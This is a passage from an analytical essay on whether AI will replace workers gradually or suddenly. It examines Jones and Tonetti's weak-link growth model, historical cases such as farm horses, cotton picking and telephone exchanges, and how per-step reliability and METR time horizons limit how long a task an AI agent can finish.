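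How the tasks combine depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, which is called weak-link production, every task is essential and the scarcest tasks hold output down, however plentiful the others are. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At that value, with two equally important tasks, doubling one raises output by 25%, and an infinite amount of it raises output by only 35%.

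The same reasoning gives a simple formula for a whole economy. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy by value. Those tasks stop limiting anything. If everything else carries on as before, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table shows this multiple for several values of s and σ.

| Share automated perfectly | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
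|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. In their second example, Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, earns half of all pay, or a third of the economy. Automating all of it perfectly would raise output by about 19% (they report 18%).

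AI can affect jobs much more than it affects output. In the cognitive-work example, AI would have taken over work that earns half of all wages, but output would have risen by less than a fifth. Weak links limit the gain in output without protecting the people whose tasks AI has taken over.

The formula also leaves out what those people do next. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%. Output would therefore grow much more in an economy where displaced office staff found new work than in one where they stayed idle, even if the AI were identical.

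Productivity would not jump when a firm automates a task either. In the model, a firm automates a task when people and machines cost the same, so the switch saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, American business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

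### Different futures, similar figures

Jones and Tonetti then add a loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They simulate two futures. In the slower one, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, where machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the faster one, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

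Growth in the slower simulation starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. Growth in the faster simulation starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Infinite income is a sign that the equations have stopped describing anything real, but it marks the point where no weak links remain.

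The figures are preliminary and have already changed. The estimated gap between machines and people was at least 5 points a year in February, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), and 3 in the March version. The two economists produced another version in May, and Jones (2026) showed updated simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given on 1 May. The table compares the values marked on the March and May charts, in date order.

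| | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Slower simulation: growth per year | 2.2%, 2.5%, 2.9% | 2.3%, 2.6%, 3.0% |
| Slower simulation: income relative to trend | 1.03, 1.13, 1.35 | 1.04, 1.15, 1.38 |
| Faster simulation: growth per year | 4.2%, 6.1%, 9.6% | 4.7%, 7.3%, 13.0% |
| Faster simulation: income relative to trend | 1.4, 2.4, 7.4 | 1.5, 3.2, 23.5 |

The slower simulation hardly changed, but final income in the faster one more than tripled. When growth causes more growth, small changes in the inputs make a very large difference after a few decades.

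The later work also appears to use a lower σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an essay Jones published in the summer, in which replacing all cognitive labour raises output by 19%. This is the March result, but with cognitive labour making up half of the economy's inputs instead of a third. With that share, the formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

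Each simulation has three possible endings, which matter more for warning than the growth rates do. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people keep 3% of the tasks for ever, growth falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the third ending, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti find that the three paths are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". During that time, nobody could tell from output figures whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or near-stagnation.

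Output data could distinguish the faster simulation from the slower one, because an economy on the faster path would be growing at more than twice the 2% a year that the United States has averaged since 1870. But the data would not show early on whether machines will ever do the last tasks, which in this model determines whether human work survives.

Everybody in the model always has a job, because the market moves workers at once to whatever tasks remain, so the slow simulation is not a forecast of slow job losses. Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines' advantage over people varies smoothly from one task to the next, which spreads out the points at which tasks switch to machines. If machines had the same advantage in many tasks, the share of tasks done by machines would jump when those tasks switched. The model therefore assumes that the switches don't bunch together and does not test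 this.

### Is past automation a fair guide?

σ largely determines how much the weak links limit output, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital overall. One survey of those studies puts the average elasticity at 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that σ should be lower than these estimates, because the estimates also reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines.

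They also point to computers. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This is what we would expect if weak links limit output, because the price of a plentiful input then falls faster than people find uses for it. But the evidence comes from an economy in which people still did much of the work. The table of multiples shows how much the gain from automation depends on whether σ stays low. At a σ of 0.75, perfect automation of cognitive work would more than triple output.

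The measurement of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic", is weaker still. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction of each task machines did in successive decades. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The published instructions for the car industry mention "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, presumably a leftover from the instructions for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

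The results are very sensitive to the estimated pace of automation. If the true pace was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The central historical finding would then nearly disappear, and so would the calibration of the slower simulation. The general logic of weak links would still hold, because it depends on σ and not on these estimates.

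Critics who expect faster change mostly dispute how long people will remain the weak link. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits production. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by around the end of this decade, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster simulation. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some work for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects that by about 2030 machines will do whichever of these tasks growth requires.

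The blogger is right that the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the industry, reflect little of recent AI. The forecast for robots has much less evidence behind it. It extends METR's curve of task lengths from computer tasks to physical work, and it assumes that the remaining problems in robotics are ordinary engineering.

The value of σ would still matter if robots arrived. The blogger expects energy to be one of the next limits, and Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the pace of organisational change. How much these limited output would again depend on how well other things could substitute for them. Such limits offer workers little comfort, because a shortage of electricity could keep output growth modest even after machines had taken most jobs, though it might also make the machines too expensive to run everywhere.

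*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes the assumptions that make the model predict slow change. The model has no separate category for AI systems that work as digital employees, whose numbers could grow with investment while the human population barely grows. It treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task, so a better machine cannot make a person faster at the bottleneck task. It also has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that specifically speeds up AI progress. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

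In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey instead expects firms to aim research at the bottleneck tasks, where the rewards are largest, as they were for the last task in the earlier $10 million example. This objection bears most directly on suddenness because, if developers respond to that incentive, the hardest tasks will reach their switching points sooner after the easy ones than in the past, when the gaps would have stretched over decades.

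## How suddenly did earlier technologies replace horses and workers?

Some people dispute that the gaps between automating one task and the next used to last for decades. In December 2025 Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Horses*, a short essay in which steady progress repeatedly ends in sudden replacement. Jones writes that engines improved by about 20% every decade for two centuries, which made no difference to horses for most of that time, but 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year, and a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against them in 2000 could expect to lose 90% ten years later. Jones then describes something similar at Anthropic, where Claude took over answering colleagues' questions.

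If replacement were usually this sudden, different firms' switching points would have to be close together. But both historical figures make replacement look significantly more sudden than it was.

### Chess and the width of human ability

The chess example's figures are inconsistent. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A 90% score requires a 382-point lead, so falling from 90% to 10% requires a swing of about 760 points, which would take about 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years at that rate, a grandmaster who started 250 points ahead would fall from 81% to 19%.

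The real pace was, if anything, a little slower. The record in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) runs from a program rated about 800, a beginner's level, in 1957 to Rybka, the first program rated above the best human, at 2,902 in 2006. That is an average of 43 points a year, and at that rate the swing takes almost 18 years. The starting figure is shaky because AI Impacts took it from a diagram whose source it could not find. Programs and people also earned their ratings largely in separate pools of games, which makes the ratings harder to compare.

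Ten years of ordinary progress would be about enough if we add the jump that AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports for the best chess programs in 2007, which was worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. But with that jump included, the example no longer shows steady progress producing a sudden result. The dates also look too late. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would already have scored only about 9% against Rybka in 2006, and the computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

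Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to best in the world. Go programs took more than 30 years, finishing in 2017 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), and draughts programs took about 38 years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) infers that a system combining many narrow skills probably would not change much faster than the individual skills, if each crosses the human range slowly and at a different time.

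That seems right for the quality of the finished work, at least under the minimum rule. Employment may still change quickly, because a firm that reaches its switching point can change over in a week.

AI has crossed the range of human performance faster in some other cases. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Grace suggests one reason general AI might also cross the range quickly. Each doubling of hardware gave chess programs only 30 to 60 points, whereas a very rough calculation for humans gives something like 300 points per doubling of brain size.

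Professional chess players still have their jobs because people pay to watch other people play, so chess is a poor guide to employment. But it is close to a best case for early warning, because a single rating puts machines and people on nearly the same scale and anyone could follow it for decades. Even so, the dates when machines overtook people differ by nine years under two sensible tests. Deep Blue won its match in 1997, but no program's rating passed the best human's until 2006.

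### The farm horse

American farms had 18.9 million horses and mules in 1930 and 7.6 million in 1950, according to official counts in *Horses and Mules*, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The number fell by 60%, or about 4.4% a year. A 90% fall over the same 20 years would have required a decline of 11% a year. Even in Illinois, where tractors spread early, the number fell by 78%. The table shows these counts alongside tractor figures from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

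| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with horses or mules | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | about 93% | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 80% | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 72% | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 54% | 47% | 88% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 31% | 72% | 97% (1960) |

The fall of roughly 90% took four decades. The annual figures in Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959) begin in 1940, and the steepest one-year drop in them was 12.6%, between 1951 and 1952.

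The essay's claim about the long period before that is better supported. The number of horses and mules on farms rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920, through most of the age of steam. During those eighty years, anyone who judged the prospects of horses by this count would have concluded that they were secure.

Weeding slowed the adoption of the tractor. Corn and cotton grow in rows, and farmers have to cultivate between the rows while the plants are growing. Early tractors crushed the crop because they sat too low and had their wheels in the wrong places. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 calculation by a writer named Gunlogson that the common type of tractor could do 77% of field operations for grains such as wheat but only 38% for row crops. Gunlogson explained that on a corn farm, the work a tractor could not do took four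 to six horses, and five or six horses could run the whole farm. A farmer who bought a tractor could therefore get rid of one or two horses at most.

Gunlogson had measured a bottleneck when only about 6% of farms in the Corn Belt had tractors. Manufacturers knew about the problem too, but few tried to solve it. International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding work on an all-purpose tractor, and the project continued only because of a special fund set aside by the company's president. The result was the Farmall, which went into commercial production in 1925. It stood high enough to clear the plants, farmers could adjust its wheels to fit the rows, and a powered shaft drove the implements behind it.

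This mattered for reasons that had nothing to do with the engine. Engines may well have improved as steadily as Andy Jones writes, but someone who tracked only their power or efficiency would have missed the change that let them replace horses on corn farms.

Gross found the effect in county records. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership grew by 0.4 percentage points more for each extra percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. From 1925 to 1930, the four main manufacturers made 759,000 tractors of the old type and 146,000 all-purpose ones. Over the next ten years, they made 167,000 of the old type and 816,000 all-purpose ones.

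Even then, horses left farms gradually. In 1940 about four fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. In the five states from Ohio to Wisconsin, the share of farms that had a tractor and no draft animals rose from 6% in 1940 to 17% in 1945, 43% in 1950 and 64% in 1954. Most farms there that switched completely therefore did so between 15 and 30 years after the Farmall. Tractors needed rubber tyres, better hitches and other improvements to take over the remaining tasks, and Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s.

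Once horses began to lose those last tasks, they lost them faster than the count of animals suggests. Csorba's figures on farm machinery imply that horses pulled the planter on about 79% of the acreage planted with corn and cotton planters in 1941, and on about 12% in 1956. Their share fell from about 74% to 5% for mowing hay, and from about 40% to 2% for sowing grain with a drill. The 1941 shares are estimates, and the two surveys used slightly different definitions, so the comparison is rough. Over the same fifteen years, the number of horses and mules fell by 72%, and many of those left did little work. Two thirds of the farms that still worked their animals in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

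### Why did farmers wait?

The price of labour explains part of the delay. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, point out that farming with horses took more labour than farming with tractors, so low wages favoured horses. Real farm wages stayed flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. The quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while its real price rose only modestly. Their model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages had stayed at their 1910 level, and a severe shortfall if tractor quality had.

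The model tracks the real spread of tractors closely, partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity each year so that the model reproduced actual farm output. It also predicts a steeper fall in the number of horses after 1940 than really happened. Still, the basic point is hard to dispute. Gunlogson's measurements showed which farms could not yet do without horses, but nobody could have learned from testing a tractor that wages would double in the 1940s.

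Horses also got cheaper as tractors spread. The real price of a grown horse in 1925 was less than half what it had been in 1915. Feed got cheaper too, partly because tractors freed land and raised farm output. Olmstead and Rhode think these lower prices slowed the switch to tractors, especially in the South. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had tractors in 1925, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920 because farms and cities elsewhere needed fewer animals.

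Manuelli and Seshadri dispute Olmstead and Rhode's argument that tractors spread more slowly because horses became cheaper to use. When they hold horse prices at their 1910 level, tractors spread at almost the same speed, because the price of the animal was a small part of the cost of using it. The main expense was feed, though, so this test leaves out most of Olmstead and Rhode's argument. Workers who accept lower pay to compete with machines could similarly delay their own replacement, as in Banerjee and Wang's model.

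### The warning that breeders heeded

Horse breeders cut back long before the herd had shrunk much. Olmstead and Rhode find that the price of a grown horse relative to the cost of raising one fell sharply in the early 1920s, and so did the number of foals. By the middle of the decade, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) as ten years before. Horses made up only 15 to 30% of the new pulling power farmers were acquiring, although farms still had about 22 million horses and mules.

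The Department of Agriculture saw the same collapse in breeding and warned of a shortage of work animals. Time magazine reported in about 1925 that the department had advised farmers to breed more mares. In 1931 the department's yearbook reported that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the herd. This was true, but farmers would never need the herd again. The collapse in breeding was a public warning some thirty years early, and the department's experts apparently misread it because they assumed that demand for horses would continue.

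The nearest equivalent for workers would be the number of people entering an occupation, which can fall long before the number already in it does. The comparison is limited because employers can lay off workers they no longer need, without waiting for them to retire. Few farmers sent their old horses to slaughter, at least before the late 1940s, so the herd shrank largely because owners did not replace the animals that died. Its average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

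Horses may have disappeared much faster from towns than from farms. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government economist's estimate that the number of horses and mules off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, which would be a fall of 82% in the last five years. The 1925 figure is doubtful, because Time magazine was still allowing for 1.8 million horses in cities at about that date. But the cropland needed to feed animals off farms shrank from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930, so most of these animals had gone by 1930. Town horses mainly pulled loads along roads, which a truck could do on its own, while farm horses had a dozen different jobs. The essay's figure of 90% in twenty years might be about right for town horses alone.

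### Cotton and the last task

Cotton is a closer parallel to the argument about workers, because people did the bottleneck task by hand. Row-crop tractors reduced the labour of ploughing and cultivating from the 1920s, but no machine could pick cotton commercially until the early 1940s. In between, one man could grow more cotton than his family could harvest, according to the National Cotton Council's *Southern Regional Project Contributions to Cotton Mechanization*.

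Inventors had been trying to mechanize cotton picking since at least 1859, the date of the first patent for a machine that sucked cotton through tubes. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes a test near Dallas in September 1924, in which an inventor pitted such a machine against an experienced field hand. The machine had four hoses, with a man tending each one. After an hour the field hand was more than 50 yards ahead, and his cotton was cleaner. The contest was a good capability evaluation of the bottleneck task, and it correctly showed that human pickers' work was safe for the time being.

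Landowners needed many hands for the harvest and commonly secured them with year-long contracts. Whatley (1985), in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, argues that these contracts discouraged landowners from mechanising other tasks while the harvest was still done by hand. The reasoning is much like Gunlogson's about corn. If a landowner has to keep a family all year to be sure of its labour at picking time, a machine that reduces the family's work in spring saves the landowner very little.

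Whatley, in *Labor for the Picking*, reports that landlords began replacing tenants and mules with wage labourers and large machines during the 1930s, about a decade before the picking machine came. Informed observers in the 1920s had expected the tenants to stay until it did, as the logic above implies. Whatley attributes the earlier change to the Depression and the government's new farm policies. Landlords still needed people to pick, but they could hire them by the season.

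This is awkward for the claim that AI replaces people only when it can do the last task. The bottleneck held in the sense that people still did the picking. But picking now gave them only some weeks of seasonal work instead of a home and a year's living. A change in the terms of employment was enough to cause that loss, without the machine getting any better at picking, the one task it could not do.

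After the mechanical cotton picker arrived, it took about two decades to replace hand picking in the United States. Practically all American cotton was machine-picked by the mid-1960s, according to the National Cotton Council. The picker worked well only on dry ground, with the weeds under control and the leaves off the plants. Growers needed better ways of killing weeds before they could do without field hands altogether.

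Heinicke and Grove conclude that the South's social institutions did little to slow the spread of the mechanical cotton picker. This need not contradict Whatley. Contracts that tied workers to the land so that they would be there for the harvest gave landowners a reason not to mechanise the earlier tasks, but that reason disappeared once a machine could do the harvest too.

It is harder to say how much of the final job loss the machine caused. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, studied twelve cotton states between 1949 and 1964. They found that mechanisation was important, but so were government farm programmes, higher wages in other industries and falling cotton prices. Someone who knew everything about picking machines would still have missed several causes of the job loss.

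### Exchanges, factories and banks

Telephone operators are the clearest case of overnight replacement. In 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Inventors had developed automatic switching some thirty years earlier, but AT&T, which ran most of the network, began large-scale conversion only around 1920 and did not finish until the late 1970s. Gross and the economist James Feigenbaum attribute the delay to AT&T having built nearly everything else in its business around operators. The company had to redesign many of those activities, and the switching equipment, before it could automate.

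Within one city, however, the change happened all at once. On a scheduled night, engineers disconnected the manual switchboards and turned on the dial system, and most of the local operators' jobs ended. AT&T converted over half the national network this way between 1920 and 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who came of age afterwards were about as likely to have work as before, mostly in offices and restaurants. But ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work.

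For an operator in Cincinnati or Denver, the company's preparations were a much better sign of when her own exchange would convert than national employment figures, which would have helped her very little. Before it could switch over, the company had to install the new equipment and give every subscriber a telephone with a dial, and neither step was secret.

Factory electrification took so long for a related reason. Paul David writes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that owners at first often used electric motors to turn the same long shafts and belts that steam engines had turned. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines to suit the flow of work, often in a new single-storey building, but owners were reluctant to scrap factories that still made money. In the early 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened,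 electric motors supplied only slightly more than half the mechanical power in American factories.

Cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s and took over a large part of tellers' work, but teller employment barely changed for decades. The economist James Bessen found that the average city branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004, but branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them. By those figures, the number of tellers in cities fell by just 7%. Teller employment fell later, as customers began to bank by phone and stopped visiting branches.

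This pattern does not hold for cash machines everywhere. Manuelli and Seshadri mention that cash machines replaced tellers rather rapidly in India, and in a preliminary analysis they attribute most of that speed to the price of the machines relative to wages. The technology was much the same in both countries.

### What separates fast cases from slow ones?

Economists often measure the spread of a technology by the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. The table gives some of these times. The tractor's time is based on its share of farm pulling power, and Manuelli and Seshadri collected the others from earlier studies.

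| Technology | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 4 to 12 |
| A group of 21 innovations | 15 |
| Most of a group of 265 innovations | 15 to 30 |
| Basic oxygen furnaces for steel | more than 20 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 |
| Tractors | a little over 30 |
| Steam locomotives | 54 |

Hybrid corn spread quickly because farmers only had to buy a different seed and could otherwise work much as before. Tractors spread more slowly because farmers also needed new implements, often more land, and a way to do every task that still required a horse. AT&T's telephone exchanges showed both patterns, with decades of preparation followed by a switch that took one night.

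Cost and profit explain much of the rest. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018) reviews evidence that the speed at which twelve industrial innovations spread depended closely on how profitable they were and how much they cost to adopt. The fit is excellent, although a good fit is easier to get with only twelve cases and a separate constant for each industry. A change in another price can also trigger adoption, as wages did for tractors. Nuclear power grew from under 4% of American electricity in 1971 to 11% in 1980, and Manuelli and Seshadri attribute this to the rise in the price of oil.

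In some respects AI is more like hybrid corn than the tractor, because firms can rent it and don't have to wait for an older asset to wear out, as farmers did with their horses. But a firm that has built its procedures around people is in something like AT&T's position, and changing those procedures could still take years.

The speed of replacement also depends on who makes the decision. Millions of farmers, who differed in what they grew and how much land they had, decided separately when to give up their horses, while AT&T decided for every operator in a city. An AI developer that releases a new model to all its customers can cause a sudden change like an AT&T cutover, but only if those customers have already made the necessary preparations.

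AI Impacts makes a more general argument against expecting jumps. Machines must be at least adequate at every part of a task before they can replace a person, so by then they are usually far better than people at some parts. If this produced large jumps, its researchers reason, large jumps would be common, because one process replaces another all the time. But when they looked for cases in which a single advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress, they had verified only about five. They also doubt that machines usually have to replace people all at once, since a new technology can generally work alongside them first.

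The cases here mostly support that. Farms used both tractors and horses for decades, and bank branches still have both cash machines and tellers. But AI Impacts counted jumps in how well technologies perform, and telephone operators lost their jobs when their exchange was converted, without any jump in performance. The rarity of performance jumps is therefore weak evidence about how often workers are replaced suddenly.

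The choice of examples biases this evidence. People remember farm horses and chess champions because machines beat them so completely, and a century later the horses' forty-year decline is easy to misremember as a collapse. Hardly anyone mentions bank tellers, who were still working at the counter in 1995. The economists' averages have a different bias because they leave out inventions that never caught on, such as the suction picker of 1924. They also count users of machines rather than people out of work, so they can miss the hundreds of sudden local layoffs during AT&T's sixty years of gradual adoption.

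A fairer test would follow every occupation in a past census, town by town, whether or not machines later took it over. Feigenbaum and Gross come closest, but they follow only one occupation, which was already known to have disappeared.

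## How does reliability at each step limit the length of task an AI can finish?

The suction picker of 1924 failed because it did its one task badly. AI agents often fail because a single mistake ruins the whole job, even when they can do every step. Longer jobs give them more chances to make such a mistake.

Kremer's multiplication gives the simplest model of this. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the job. It then finishes a job of n steps with probability p^n. The longest job it can finish with a success rate of s is

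n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success at each step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Halving the error rate at each step roughly doubles the length of task an AI can finish. Whatever the per-step success rate p, the task length an AI can finish 80% of the time is about a third of the length it can finish 50% of the time, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. The length it can finish 99% of the time is about a seventieth of the 50% length.

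If an AI's reliability at each step rose from 99% to 99.9%, the change would hardly show on a chart of single-step scores, but the share of hundred-step jobs it finished correctly would rise from 37% to 90%. If an employer would switch to AI at a success rate between those two figures, a gain of less than one percentage point at each step is enough to cause the switch.

### Was the suddenness in the marking?

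Researchers argued about the same arithmetic before anyone was measuring AI agents this way. In 2022, some described "emergent" abilities, which small language models seemed to lack completely and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. A typical test counted a sum as right only if every digit was right. When they scored the same answers by how far each was from the correct one, most of the jump became a smooth improvement.

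The same pattern holds for a job of twenty steps. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the share of jobs finished rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. Someone who looked only at finished jobs would have seen little evidence of the agent's ability at the start, although it was already getting four steps in five right.

Scoring does not explain every case, though. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. This held even with smoother scores, so using them on those tasks would have given no earlier warning.

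Even if a score rises smoothly, the effects may be abrupt. A pass-or-fail score is the right measure when a nearly finished job is worthless and nobody is there to repair it, as with a payment to the wrong account. If a programmer checks the work, code with one bug may still save most of a day, so partial credit describes its value better. But an employer deciding whether to keep the programmer needs to know how often the code would work with no programmer to check it.

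### Adding up numbers from a dictionary

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that requires almost nothing except reliability. They gave language models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers supply all the knowledge and planning the task requires.

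They tested seven models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

Part of the reason is that accuracy fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors in the history, the worse the models did. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect when the history had no errors but still got worse when it did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It breaks the assumption that mistakes are independent, since one mistake makes the next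 more likely.

Models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer did not have this problem, and they could also do far more in one go. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. A forecast extrapolated from the non-reasoning models would have missed this improvement, which came from a change in training method.

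The researchers then measured how many steps leading models of 2025 could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If mistakes were independent, these results would mean one mistake in about every 9,750, 1,940 and 540 steps, respectively. The three models would then score 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% on a test of single steps. A test with a few hundred questions could hardly distinguish them, even though GPT-5 could do a task about eighteen times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

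The scoring in this experiment gave no credit for noticing and correcting mistakes, which can matter more than anything else in real work. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, and a check after each step catches nine in ten mistakes, letting the agent redo those steps. Only about one step in a thousand then goes wrong unnoticed, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to nearly 690. A test of single steps without the check would show no change. Noticing one's own mistakes is therefore a plausible example of a missing skill that many occupations share. It helps only if the agent can undo the mistake, which is usually possible in software but may not be for a pharmacist who has handed over the wrong bottle.

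### Measuring tasks by the clock

Most work does not divide into equal steps, so METR's time horizons use human expert time instead. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the timing works. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits the curve

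success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours. It usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

On the original 170 tasks, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, on which the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161). The four-month doubling that Newsroom America attributed to the original chart matches the 131-day figure. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. The new set lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. These figures predate March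 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

A steady doubling in human time need not mean steady progress by other measures. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how human time relates to difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in METR's newer estimates, so its successors started near the bottom of the easier range.

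### Do AI agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that the simple step model explains METR's curves. If an agent has the same small chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, and the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the ratio was about 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

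People's success rate fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they achieved over 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, although Ord noted that mixing people of different ability would have a similar effect.

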